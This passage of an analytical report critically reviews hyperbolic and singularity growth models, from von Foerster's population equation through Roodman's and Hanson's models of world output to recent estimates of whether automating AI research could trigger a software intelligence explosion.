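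Kremer's loop depends on prosperity leading to more people. Before the demographic transition, a good harvest meant more surviving children, but afterwards richer families had fewer children. Kremer included this reversal in a version of his model to account for the modern slowdown. The 1960 equation couldn't represent the change because its only variable was the number of people. It required a world of 4 billion to grow faster than a world of 3 billion, however many children people wanted. In this report's terms, the transition was a regime shift because the rule linking N to its growth rate stopped holding, and the rule itself could not have been used to predict when that would happen.

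Cohen says in Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." This is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends with a call for people to do so. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, which is the reduction the peoplo-stat required. The decline happened without central control, although some governments, China's above all, used coercion. The population is still growing because death rates have also fallen a long way.

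A woman who wrote to von Foerster in November 1960 forecast the next sixty years better than the equation did. She lived in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, had two teenage daughters, was pregnant again in middle age, and had read about the paper. In her letter, which MacEachern found in the archive, she told him that if women were free to have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon take care of itself.

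Even without the transition, the hyperbola could not have lasted until 2026. No country has sustained a natural increase much above 4% a year for long, and the formula's growth rate passes 4% in 2002. By the middle of 2025, the world's population would have to double in less time than a pregnancy takes.

### Why the good fit gave no warning

The equation matched two thousand years of population estimates to within 7%, but its growth rate went wrong after little more than a decade and its total after about 35 years. The close fit gave no warning of this. Von Foerster and colleagues reasoned that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, measured against the length of the record, and could therefore predict doomsday to within about ten years. But that 4% covered far more growth than the whole record. The margin of error also reflected only how precisely the data determine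 T if the equation is correct and stays correct, and did not include the probability that the equation would fail.

Falling birth rates were already a warning that the formula might fail. They had been declining in France since about 1800 and in much of Europe since the late nineteenth century, and demographers had described the transition by the 1940s. The slowdown in rich countries didn't show in the world total because fast growth in poor ones more than made up for it. United Nations demographers project births and deaths separately for each age group, and in the mid-1970s their medium projection for 2000 was 6.25 billion, within 2% of the actual figure. The doomsday formula, which had just passed its first check in *Science*, gave about 7 billion for the same year.

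This case shows that a long record of acceleration is evidence about the conditions that held during the record. To extend it, a forecaster needs separate reasons to think that each link in the feedback loop will keep working. Kremer's loop may still have operated for most of human history, and growth did accelerate as population rose from some 300 million to 3 billion. One case also does not show that every hyperbola breaks well before its date.

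### A peak in place of the singularity

The physicist Victor Yakovenko has refitted the curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. A hyperbola is easy to recognise if one plots 1/N against time, because it becomes a straight line sloping down to zero at the blow-up date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found two such lines with a bend between them. Both belong to the equation

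dN/dt = N/S + N²/C

As in Moravec's dV/dt = V(1 + V), growth is exponential at first and becomes hyperbolic once the squared term dominates. For most of history S was 2,800 years, so the population doubled about every 1,900 years, and the fit pointed to a singularity in 3130. If that trend had continued, about 800 million people would be alive today. The constants changed around 1693. C fell to about a quarter of its old value, which made the hyperbolic term four times as strong and moved the singularity up to 2030.

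On this reading, population did not follow a single hyperbola for two thousand years. The equation had already failed once, around 1700, when growth sped up, which undercuts the 1960 paper's claim that Charlemagne or Elizabeth I could have roughly predicted doomsday. Yakovenko attributes the speed-up to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and points out that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But a speed-up around 1700 is hard to explain this way, because few places outside Britain burned much coal before 1800.

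After 2000 the plotted points bend away from the line and no longer head for zero. To follow them, Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with

N = C/√[(2030 - t)² + 32²]

Long before 2030, the 32 has little effect and the curve is nearly the old hyperbola. Close to 2030, the 32 keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the curve has a smooth peak of 8.23 billion people instead of a singularity. The peak is 64 years wide, measured from 1998 to 2062, the dates when population is 71% of the maximum. The equation dN/dt = N²/C gives the same curve if N is a complex number whose magnitude is the population. The blow-up then happens at 2030 - 32i, which is not a real-valued date.

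The mathematics was chosen to remove an infinity and does not account for births or deaths. Yakovenko suggests that growth cannot keep accelerating once its time scale is as short as a human life, and 64 years is close to that. However, population in 2026 is already above the predicted maximum and growing at more than 0.8% a year, twice the rate on the curve. The predicted decline is even harder to believe. Because the curve is symmetrical, population would have to fall from 8.2 to 5.8 billion between 2030 and 2062, or by 75 million a year. Only a little over 60 million people now die each year, so at present death rates the population would not shrink that fast even if all births stopped. Yakovenko allows that the peak may come a decade or two later than forecast, while the United Nations expects it in the mid-2080s.

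The blow-up date was never well determined, because a slight change in the equation's power let it fit dates twenty years apart. Yakovenko recounts that Johansen and Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the data up to 2000. All three fits were decent, with powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 instead of von Foerster's 0.990.

### Could AI close the loop again?

The blogger Scott Alexander, building on conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argued in 2019 that the demographic transition had cancelled the singularity and that AI might bring it back. For thousands of years, more wealth meant more food, more people and so more inventors. When people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, wealth went into machines instead. A tractor can replace farm workers, but it doesn't invent anything, so more wealth no longer led to more inventors. AI that can do research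 would restore that link, because money could buy more AI systems, whose inventions would generate more money. Alexander thought this could restore hyperbolic growth even if the AI were not much smarter than people, until some other bottleneck appeared.

The argument focuses on the right link, the one that failed in the twentieth century, and AI systems already do part of the research. But Alexander called it very speculative, and it leaves out several steps. Money has to buy the whole research process, including experiments and whatever judgement the AI still lacks, because otherwise the scarce part limits the speed of research. New ideas must not become harder to find so quickly that the extra researchers only keep progress from slowing. The growth exponent of the new loop would also have to be above 1, and nobody can estimate it from the population record, because that record comes from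 a loop that depended on births.

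## World output: one accelerating equation or a series of separate growth modes

When population growth slowed in the twentieth century, the world economy kept growing because output per person rose. Gross world product (GWP), the world's total annual economic output, may therefore be a better measure than population of a feedback loop involving ideas and wealth. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years.

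Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted the history of world output with one equation in which a larger economy grows faster, and found a finite-time singularity with a median date of 2047. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted it with a few exponentials with regime shifts between them, and concluded that the next shift could produce an economy that doubles every two weeks.

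### How economists estimate ancient output

Nobody measured GWP before modern times, so economists multiply a guess at population by a guess at income per person. Roodman starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a GWP of $1.6 billion. The $400 is economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. From the year 1 onwards, Roodman uses Maddison's income estimates and fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This assumption goes wrong at the Black Death, when the series has world income per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the plague.

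The population figures come mostly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that they occasionally guessed. Other published series rarely differ from one another by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because scholars copied and adjusted each other's estimates. A database built for climate modelling gives error ranges of ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for the year 1, ±25% for 1700 and ±5% for 1900.

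Hanson used an older series by the economist Brad De Long. De Long estimated ancient incomes by applying the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries to the distant past. His method shows income per person rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later found a slight fall. De Long also added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods, but made no such adjustment for earlier centuries, which exaggerates the modern acceleration. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted newer population estimates. One of these, half a million people around 750,000 BCE, seems to contain an arithmetic error, because Roodman multiplied the same source's area by its population density and got almost 10 million.

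Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so changes in GWP before then mostly reflect changes in population. A good fit to early GWP is therefore not independent evidence for the population hyperbola.

### One equation with chance built in

Roodman's equation adds losses and luck to the power law. With Y for GWP and a for the growth exponent (Roodman writes it as 1 + B), it is

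dY = (sY^a + δY) dt + σY^((a+1)/2) dW

The term sY^a is the feedback. Society reinvests part of its output in people, machines and knowledge, which raise output further, and s measures how much growth this produces. The term δY is a gain or loss of a constant percentage, whatever the economy's size. Roodman's estimates of δ are negative and tiny, about −0.004% a year in the fit to a million years of data. Such slow depreciation makes sense if a society mainly accumulates ideas.

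The last term represents chance. At every instant, dW pushes output up or down at random, independently of all earlier pushes, and σ sets the size of the pushes. A plague or an invention changes the level of output, which then affects later growth through the feedback term. In one simulated history, the wheel might be invented a thousand years early, making everything after it happen earlier too.

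Roodman chose the power (a+1)/2 because it makes the equation solvable, not because it has economic meaning. He solves the equation by tracking X = 1/Y^(a-1) instead of Y. Without losses or luck, X falls in a straight line and reaches zero when Y becomes infinite. With them, X varies randomly according to an equation that financial economists use for interest rates, and exact formulas give the probability that X has reached zero by any given date.

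Roodman chose the four constants that made the whole series of GWP estimates most probable under the equation, calculating the probability of each estimate from the previous one and the number of years between them. This method can handle very uneven gaps (5,000 years between the first two estimates, nine between the last two). It also lets shocks build on one another within a gap, whereas Kremer's fit to population added an error at the end of each gap. When Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories, the estimates of the exponent from Kremer's method scattered almost three times as widely as those from his own.

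For the period from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the growth exponent is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the economy therefore raises its growth rate by just under half. The feedback is weaker than in the population hyperbola but still strong enough to produce a blow-up.

### How well it fits and when it blows up

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE, and real GWP mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This match overstates the model's accuracy, because he had fitted its constants to the same data. In a harder test, he fitted the equation only to the data before a given date and then forecast the next value. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though those fits already included early industrial growth. Since 1960, GWP has been at low percentiles of the forecasts. If the equation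 were right, the percentiles would be scattered at random, so it captures neither the surge of the nineteenth century nor the steadiness of recent growth.

If the simulated economy starts from the GWP of 2019, the chance that it never blows up is about 1 in 10^69. The median blow-up date is 2047, and *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's account for general readers, gives a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. This range covers only the uncertainty about the median, and individual simulated futures also vary by chance. The probabilities in the technical paper imply that, even if the fitted constants were exactly right, one simulated future in 20 would blow up before about 2039 and one in 20 after about 2059.

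The table shows how the date changes with the data.

| Data | Growth exponent | Median blow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with the uncertain early values lowered | 1.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with the uncertain early values raised | 1.62 | 2043 |
| GWP from 1 million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
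| GWP from 1 million BCE, annual values after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| GWP from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| De Long's GWP from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 1.52 | 2022 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | about 1.5 | 2175 |

The ancient estimates are poor, but this hardly affects the singularity date, at least if they are all wrong in the same direction. The last two decades of data matter much more. The median date was 2031 with data up to 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, in both cases about 30 years after the data ended.

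The predicted blow-up date recedes because expected growth in the equation depends only on the current level of output, not on recent growth. For an economy the size of the world's in 2019, the fitted curve gives growth of 6.4% a year, but actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000. The model treats this shortfall as random, with no effect on future growth. If we keep the exponent a at 1.55 but start from actual growth g of about 3% a year, the formula 1/[(a-1)g] puts the blow-up 60 years away, in the mid-2080s.

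The fitted curve puts world output in 2026 about two-thirds above its 2019 level, while the actual increase is less than a quarter. Roughly one in six of the model's simulated futures would show growth this low, so the shortfall doesn't refute the model. But those futures occur only because the fitted noise is very large, with typical swings of about 10% a year at today's level of output. Actual world output is several times steadier. Roodman warned that tying the noise to the growth exponent, which he did to keep the equation solvable, could distort the estimate of how much luck matters.

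### The case for 2052

Johansen and Sornette gave a narrower range for the date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, they concluded that population, GWP and six stock market indices were all compatible with a singularity in 2052 ± 10 years.

Johansen and Sornette's plain power laws gave later dates: 2078 for population, and 2067 and 2068 for two American stock indices, the S&P and the Dow Jones. The dates were poorly determined, so they added waves to the curve, each shorter than the last by a constant ratio, a pattern they had previously reported in share prices before crashes. The new curve for population had three more constants and a best date of 2056. To get the error bar, they repeated the fit with a few data points added or removed at either end. Seven of the eight versions agreed fairly well, and the two researchers set aside the eighth, which ended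 in 1970.

The economic data support this date less than the abstract suggests. The paper found GWP fits with singularities in 2040, 2050 and 2060 all satisfactory. Its best Dow Jones fit gave 2053, but only after it had rejected most of the candidate fits, largely because their waves did not resemble those before earlier crashes. That fit also predicted that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow passed 36,000 in late 2021 and 40,000 in 2024, and it began 2026 at about 48,000.

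Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as a change of regime that friction and finite size smooth out, and they see the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as its beginning. On this interpretation, both faster and slower growth would confirm the date.

### Why Roodman takes an impossible forecast seriously

Roodman calls the result implausible because it breaks the laws of physics and conflicts with the steady growth of rich countries. But he thinks it should make people less confident in the usual forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing and poor countries catch up. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that forecasts improve when people look at the record of similar cases as well as the details of the case itself. Roodman treats the long history of GWP as that record.

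He also argues that economic theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, machinery and skills is like adding a second copy of the economy, which doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation, reinvestment is four times as large, so each input grows from 2 to 6. Because the inputs have tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the previous generation.

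Robert Solow's standard growth model of the 1950s avoids a singularity because labour and technology grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy becomes. Steady growth is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. When Roodman let output feed back on every input, the economy nearly always exploded or decayed. He simulated two economies whose starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differed by 0.3%. One escaped from poverty and exploded around 1800, while the other declined for ever. Having several inputs doesn't remove the singularity, but it can make the date extremely sensitive to the economy's starting point.

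Explosive growth is also hard to rule out by assuming that ideas get harder to find. American data suggest that doubling the level of technology cuts the progress that a research dollar buys to about an eighth. In Roodman's example, the tendency to explode would disappear only if a doubling cut that progress to less than 1/512 of its previous level.

In Roodman's model, a fixed stock of natural resources slows growth but doesn't prevent the blow-up. When he let resources renew by 0.1% a year and let production deplete them, the explosion came about 1,000 years sooner, because resources built up while the economy was small. The boom then exhausted them, and output fell to almost nothing. He doesn't offer this as a forecast, because people in the model can't react to the shortage, but the result shows that the same feedback can produce a rise like the historical one and end in collapse.

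He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could shoot up or crash. He considers AI the most likely cause of another surge, which would stay finite because innovations take time to spread. This is a fair argument against ruling out much faster growth, but a weak one for 2047, because the richest countries have already grown steadily for generations, which the theory struggles to explain.

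### Growth in separate steps

In Hanson's model, the economy grows exponentially in one mode until a faster mode, which started out too small to notice, becomes large enough to dominate. The model has no continuous feedback. Hanson suggests that a new mode might need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can start.

In his first version, GWP is a sum of four exponentials with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year mode, which dominates from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious meaning, and Hanson thought it was there only to smooth the transition from farming to industry. His preferred version has three modes and controls the smoothness directly. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

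(x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is ordinary addition. A larger p makes the switch more sudden, and a p close to zero makes it very slow. The fitted values are 2.4 for the shift to farming and 0.094 for the shift to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while industry and farming improved each other.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth of output due to the mode |
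| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | none (brain size only) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150-fold | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250-fold | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140-fold | over 590-fold so far |

Both versions have average errors below 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But they have eight adjustable constants, and a hyperbola has at most three.

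The economy has never grown fast enough to double in 6.3 years, but the model reaches that pace only once the shift to industry is complete. In the model, that shift was half complete in 2020, when growth should have been about 5.5% a year on its way to 11%. Actual growth around then was about 3%, or nearly 4% with De Long's allowance for better goods. The sum of four exponentials, with its 15-year doubling time, has come closer to the actual rate.

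### Dating the next shift

To date the next shift, Hanson assumed it would resemble the earlier ones. Each mode had multiplied output by some factor before a faster one took over, and each shift had shortened the doubling time by some factor. He applied these factors to the industrial mode one at a time. Dividing its doubling time of 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives new doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

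| Model | What repeats | Possible dates of the next shift | New doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three modes | Total growth due to each mode | 1976, 1996, 2072 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Three modes | Growth while the mode dominates | 2067, 2075, 2120 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Four exponentials | Total growth due to each mode | 1963, 2032, 2066, 2162 | 18 days to 4 years |

Three of these dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000, because industry had already outgrown some of the earlier modes. The rest run from 2032 to 2162. His estimates also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a mailing-list post, he expected a shift within about 50 years to a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he writes that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

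The past speed-ups support the range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks only weakly. Even if the next speed-up is another random draw from the same distribution as the first three, the chance that it falls between the smallest and the largest of them is only one half. Excluding animal brains, whose growth isn't economic output, leaves two shifts and a chance of one third. The range therefore has at best an even chance of being right, before allowing for doubts about the data or the possibility that no faster mode exists.

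Hanson also tested the models on data that stopped in 1900. The four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the shift to industry to 2060 instead of 2020. That was a 40-year error about a shift already under way, so the model is unlikely to be more accurate about one that hasn't started.

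A shift to a faster growth mode would give little warning. In Hanson's illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### Can the data separate steps from a smooth curve?

At a coarse scale, Hanson's series of growth modes resembles Roodman's smooth curve. In the three-mode model, hunting multiplied output 480-fold before growth became 250 times faster, and farming multiplied it 190-fold before growth became 140 times faster. A power law with a growth exponent of about 1.9 would link growth to output in the same way. If the pattern continued, an economy that doubled every two weeks would reach the next shift in about four months and then double every two hours or so. The lengths of the modes would have a finite sum, so the series would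 also reach a singularity in finite time. Roodman made this point in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel's critique of the smooth model. Hanson thought that physical limits would stop the sequence within a few decades.

If world output follows a single accelerating equation, growth should already be speeding up, whereas if it moves through separate growth modes, growth can stay constant for a long time and then jump, or the final jump may already have happened.

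To tell the two views apart, we need to know whether growth accelerated between the start of farming and the start of industry. Garfinkel fitted a power law to population estimates up to 1700 and got a growth exponent between about 0.8 and 1.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. Paul Christiano objected that such fits give too much weight to noise. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold, far more than anyone believes. But he conceded that this argument depends on the estimate for the year 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible. The estimate for the year 1 could be off by up to 75% either way, so the data can't settle the question.

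Other evidence is mixed. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for sudden jumps, in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BCE and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE. By this measure farming arrived in a jump and industry did not, which agrees with Hanson's fitted values of p. Garfinkel had collected radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming caused separate bursts of growth in different regions, and Roodman found them persuasive. These studies and the run of high values from 1820 to 1913 led him to accept that growth may come in episodes, all of which might be over, though he said he knew of no simple equation that produces such episodes.

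That is a serious gap in the stepped model. Without a cause for the shifts, a forecaster has only their spacing to go on.

### Signs of an approaching explosion

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus 2021) takes a different approach, asking whether the economy already shows the signs expected shortly before an explosion. Its model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and other fast-improving assets. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace one input with the other. If it is below 1, scarce labour limits growth however good the machines become. If it is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income until the economy consists almost entirely of machines making more machines.

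Growth then rises in proportion to the quality of the machines, which improves exponentially. Output therefore grows as a double exponential and never becomes infinite, so Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. In his main example, which Hanson quotes in *Failed Singularity Model*, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years.

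Nordhaus checked six signs against American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes |
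| Unmeasured gains from computing showing up in other industries | No |

Two of Nordhaus's six tests pass. He extended both trends to estimate when they would reach the levels at which growth explodes in his model. Capital's share of income, rising by about half a percentage point a year, would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

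The tests are better at detecting an explosion than at dating one. Nordhaus extended the trend in capital's share linearly, but in his own model growth speeds up as the threshold approaches. His data also predate today's AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows the same six signs in *Tracking the economic singularity*, and cautions that these signs would be consistent with an AI-driven take-off but would not prove that one is coming.

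American figures up to 2025 show no explosion in growth. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. It also cited the economist Jason Furman's estimate that about 90% of economic growth in the first half of that year came from spending on data centres and related equipment. That spending is a cost of building AI and gives little evidence of what AI produces. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compared the period through 2025 with 2013 to 2019. Output grew about as fast as before with slower growth in labour, which could be a sign of automation, but capital growth had also slowed, whereas in Nordhaus's model it should speed up.

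### From infinite output to superhuman AI

Infinite output and superhuman AI are different things, and neither Roodman's equation nor Hanson's includes AI. Roodman's equation describes an economy in which people did the work and had the ideas. It gives the date when output would become infinite if the same feedback continued.

AI could connect the two by doing people's work, as in Alexander's argument about population. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* explains that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour very effectively. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that growth would be much faster than today if machines could do all production, including making more machines. If machines could also do the research, they would improve themselves and growth would accelerate.

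Neither step has to coincide with superhuman AI. Machines that did ordinary jobs as well as an average worker, at a fraction of the cost, could greatly increase GWP without outperforming the best humans at anything. An AI that surpassed every scientist might have little effect on GWP for years if it took that long to get permits and build factories and power stations.

If AI were to cause Roodman's explosion, it would have to take over much of the world's work well before 2047. On his fitted curve, annual growth in world output is 8.5% in 2026, passes 10% in 2029 and 20% in 2038, and reaches 30% in 2041.

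## AI that speeds up AI research: the software feedback model

AI could speed up its own development long before it took over much of the world's work. Only a few thousand people do research on the most advanced AI systems, and most of that research happens on computers. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to calculate how fast AI would improve if AI systems did all of this research. They used an equation that economists had developed to model research by humans. It adds diminishing returns to the kind of loop Solomonoff and Moravec described.

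### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995. With L for the amount of research labour and A for the level of technology, it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1-β)

In the AI version, A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful thinking it can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Better algorithms, training methods and data raise A. The constant δ only sets the units.

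The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Economists usually expect it to be below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and the exponent β measures how quickly the remaining ones get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling takes the team twice as long as the one before.

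Steady exponential progress therefore requires a growing workforce. Suppose L grows at a rate n and A at a rate g. The growth rate of A stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so λn = βg and

g = (λ/β)n

The returns ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles each time research effort doubles. As long as people do the research, r affects how fast software improves, but progress cannot run away, because better software doesn't produce more researchers.

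### When AI systems are the researchers

Under full automation, the research workforce consists of copies of the software. Their number is proportional to the available computing power C times the efficiency A. If C stays fixed, L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^(1-β) = A^(1+λ-β)

This is the power law with growth exponent a = 1 + λ - β. It has a finite-time singularity if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β-λ) times as long as the last.

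Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the two possible outcomes with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Each later doubling needs three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the other.

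| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (× 1.5) | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. When the number of papers triples, r is 0.63 and progress slows. When the number rises by half, r is 1.71 and the doubling times add up to eight months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months.

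Software can improve quickly even if the feedback fizzles. Eth and Davidson consider a first doubling that takes one month. If r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. They think this is roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today from all causes combined. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the whole infinite series takes less than three months.

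### How researchers estimate r

Because g = rn, one can measure r before AI does any research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency (g) by the growth rate of research effort (n). For example, the median family of computer algorithms has improved by about 28% a year on large problems, while the American computing workforce grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson place little trust in this estimate.

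They rely more on estimates by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in a field as its measure of effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant field, but its 90% range for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust the figures by judgement. Techniques applied after the main training run might double r, and so might new abilities, which efficiency measurements miss. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stays fixed, because the record comes from years when it was growing rapidly. The adjustments are as large as the differences between the fields, so the data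 alone don't show whether r is above 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) looked at AI laboratories instead of whole fields. On a common scale, they estimated annual growth of 1.3 for research computing power, 0.85 for research staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, combined inputs grow at 1.15 and r is about 0.96. This is almost exactly on the boundary, before allowing for the effect of holding computing power fixed.

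### A jump at the start and a ceiling at the end

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, added two features to the model. The first is a jump in the speed of progress when full automation begins, because the research workforce becomes much larger. The second is a limit on how far software can improve on fixed hardware, which means r must eventually fall.

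They imagined replacing every human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give 900 times as much research labour. They guessed that this would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. One of their sources was a survey of only five AI researchers, whose estimates for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

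They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, and estimated about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after the jump. They set the ceiling 6 to 16 powers of ten above the software's starting efficiency and lowered r by the same amount with each doubling, so that it reached zero at the ceiling.

Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of them, software improvements alone produced more than three years' worth of AI progress in one year, where a year's worth means progress at the recent rate from software and computing power combined. In about 20%, they produced more than ten years' worth.

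The 60% figure depends heavily on the initial jump. In the model, software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up that neither grew nor faded would alone produce four years of progress in one. The ceiling also makes the acceleration shorter than the word "explosion" suggests. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after five or six doublings. Progress then begins to slow, with most of the distance to the ceiling still to cover.

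### Seventeen months to tenfold progress

In September 2026, Alan Chan and 21 co-authors brought the model to a wider audience in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to Dong's (2026) summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the paper put r between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research.

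Its central estimates, which Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reuse, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The returns ratio is therefore 1.39 and the growth exponent also happens to be 1.39. Each doubling takes 2^(-0.39), or 0.76, times as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the first nine take

4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 17.3 months

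By then the software is 512 times as efficient as at the start. The tenth doubling takes 12 days, so progress is about 11 times as fast as it was at the start. This agrees with the paper's headline result, a tenfold acceleration in about a year and a half, after which a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks. The equation's solution becomes infinite after 19 months. Chan and his co-authors take this as the point where the model breaks down, and Li and colleagues stress that their own calculations with these values are illustrations, not forecasts.

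The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is close to the recent pace of software progress. Eth and Davidson estimate that pace at one doubling every six months, and Davidson and Houlden at one every three months. The calculation therefore includes no initial jump in pace. Eth and Davidson suggest that doublings might take a month or two when full automation begins. If the first doubling took 1.5 months and the exponents stayed the same, nine doublings would take less than six months.

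The choice of exponents could move the result further in the other direction. If λ stays at 1.40 and r rises from 1.2 to 1.9, the time needed for a tenfold acceleration falls from 27 months to 11. But r only determines whether progress accelerates. The rate of acceleration depends on λ - β, so two models with the same r can have very different timetables.

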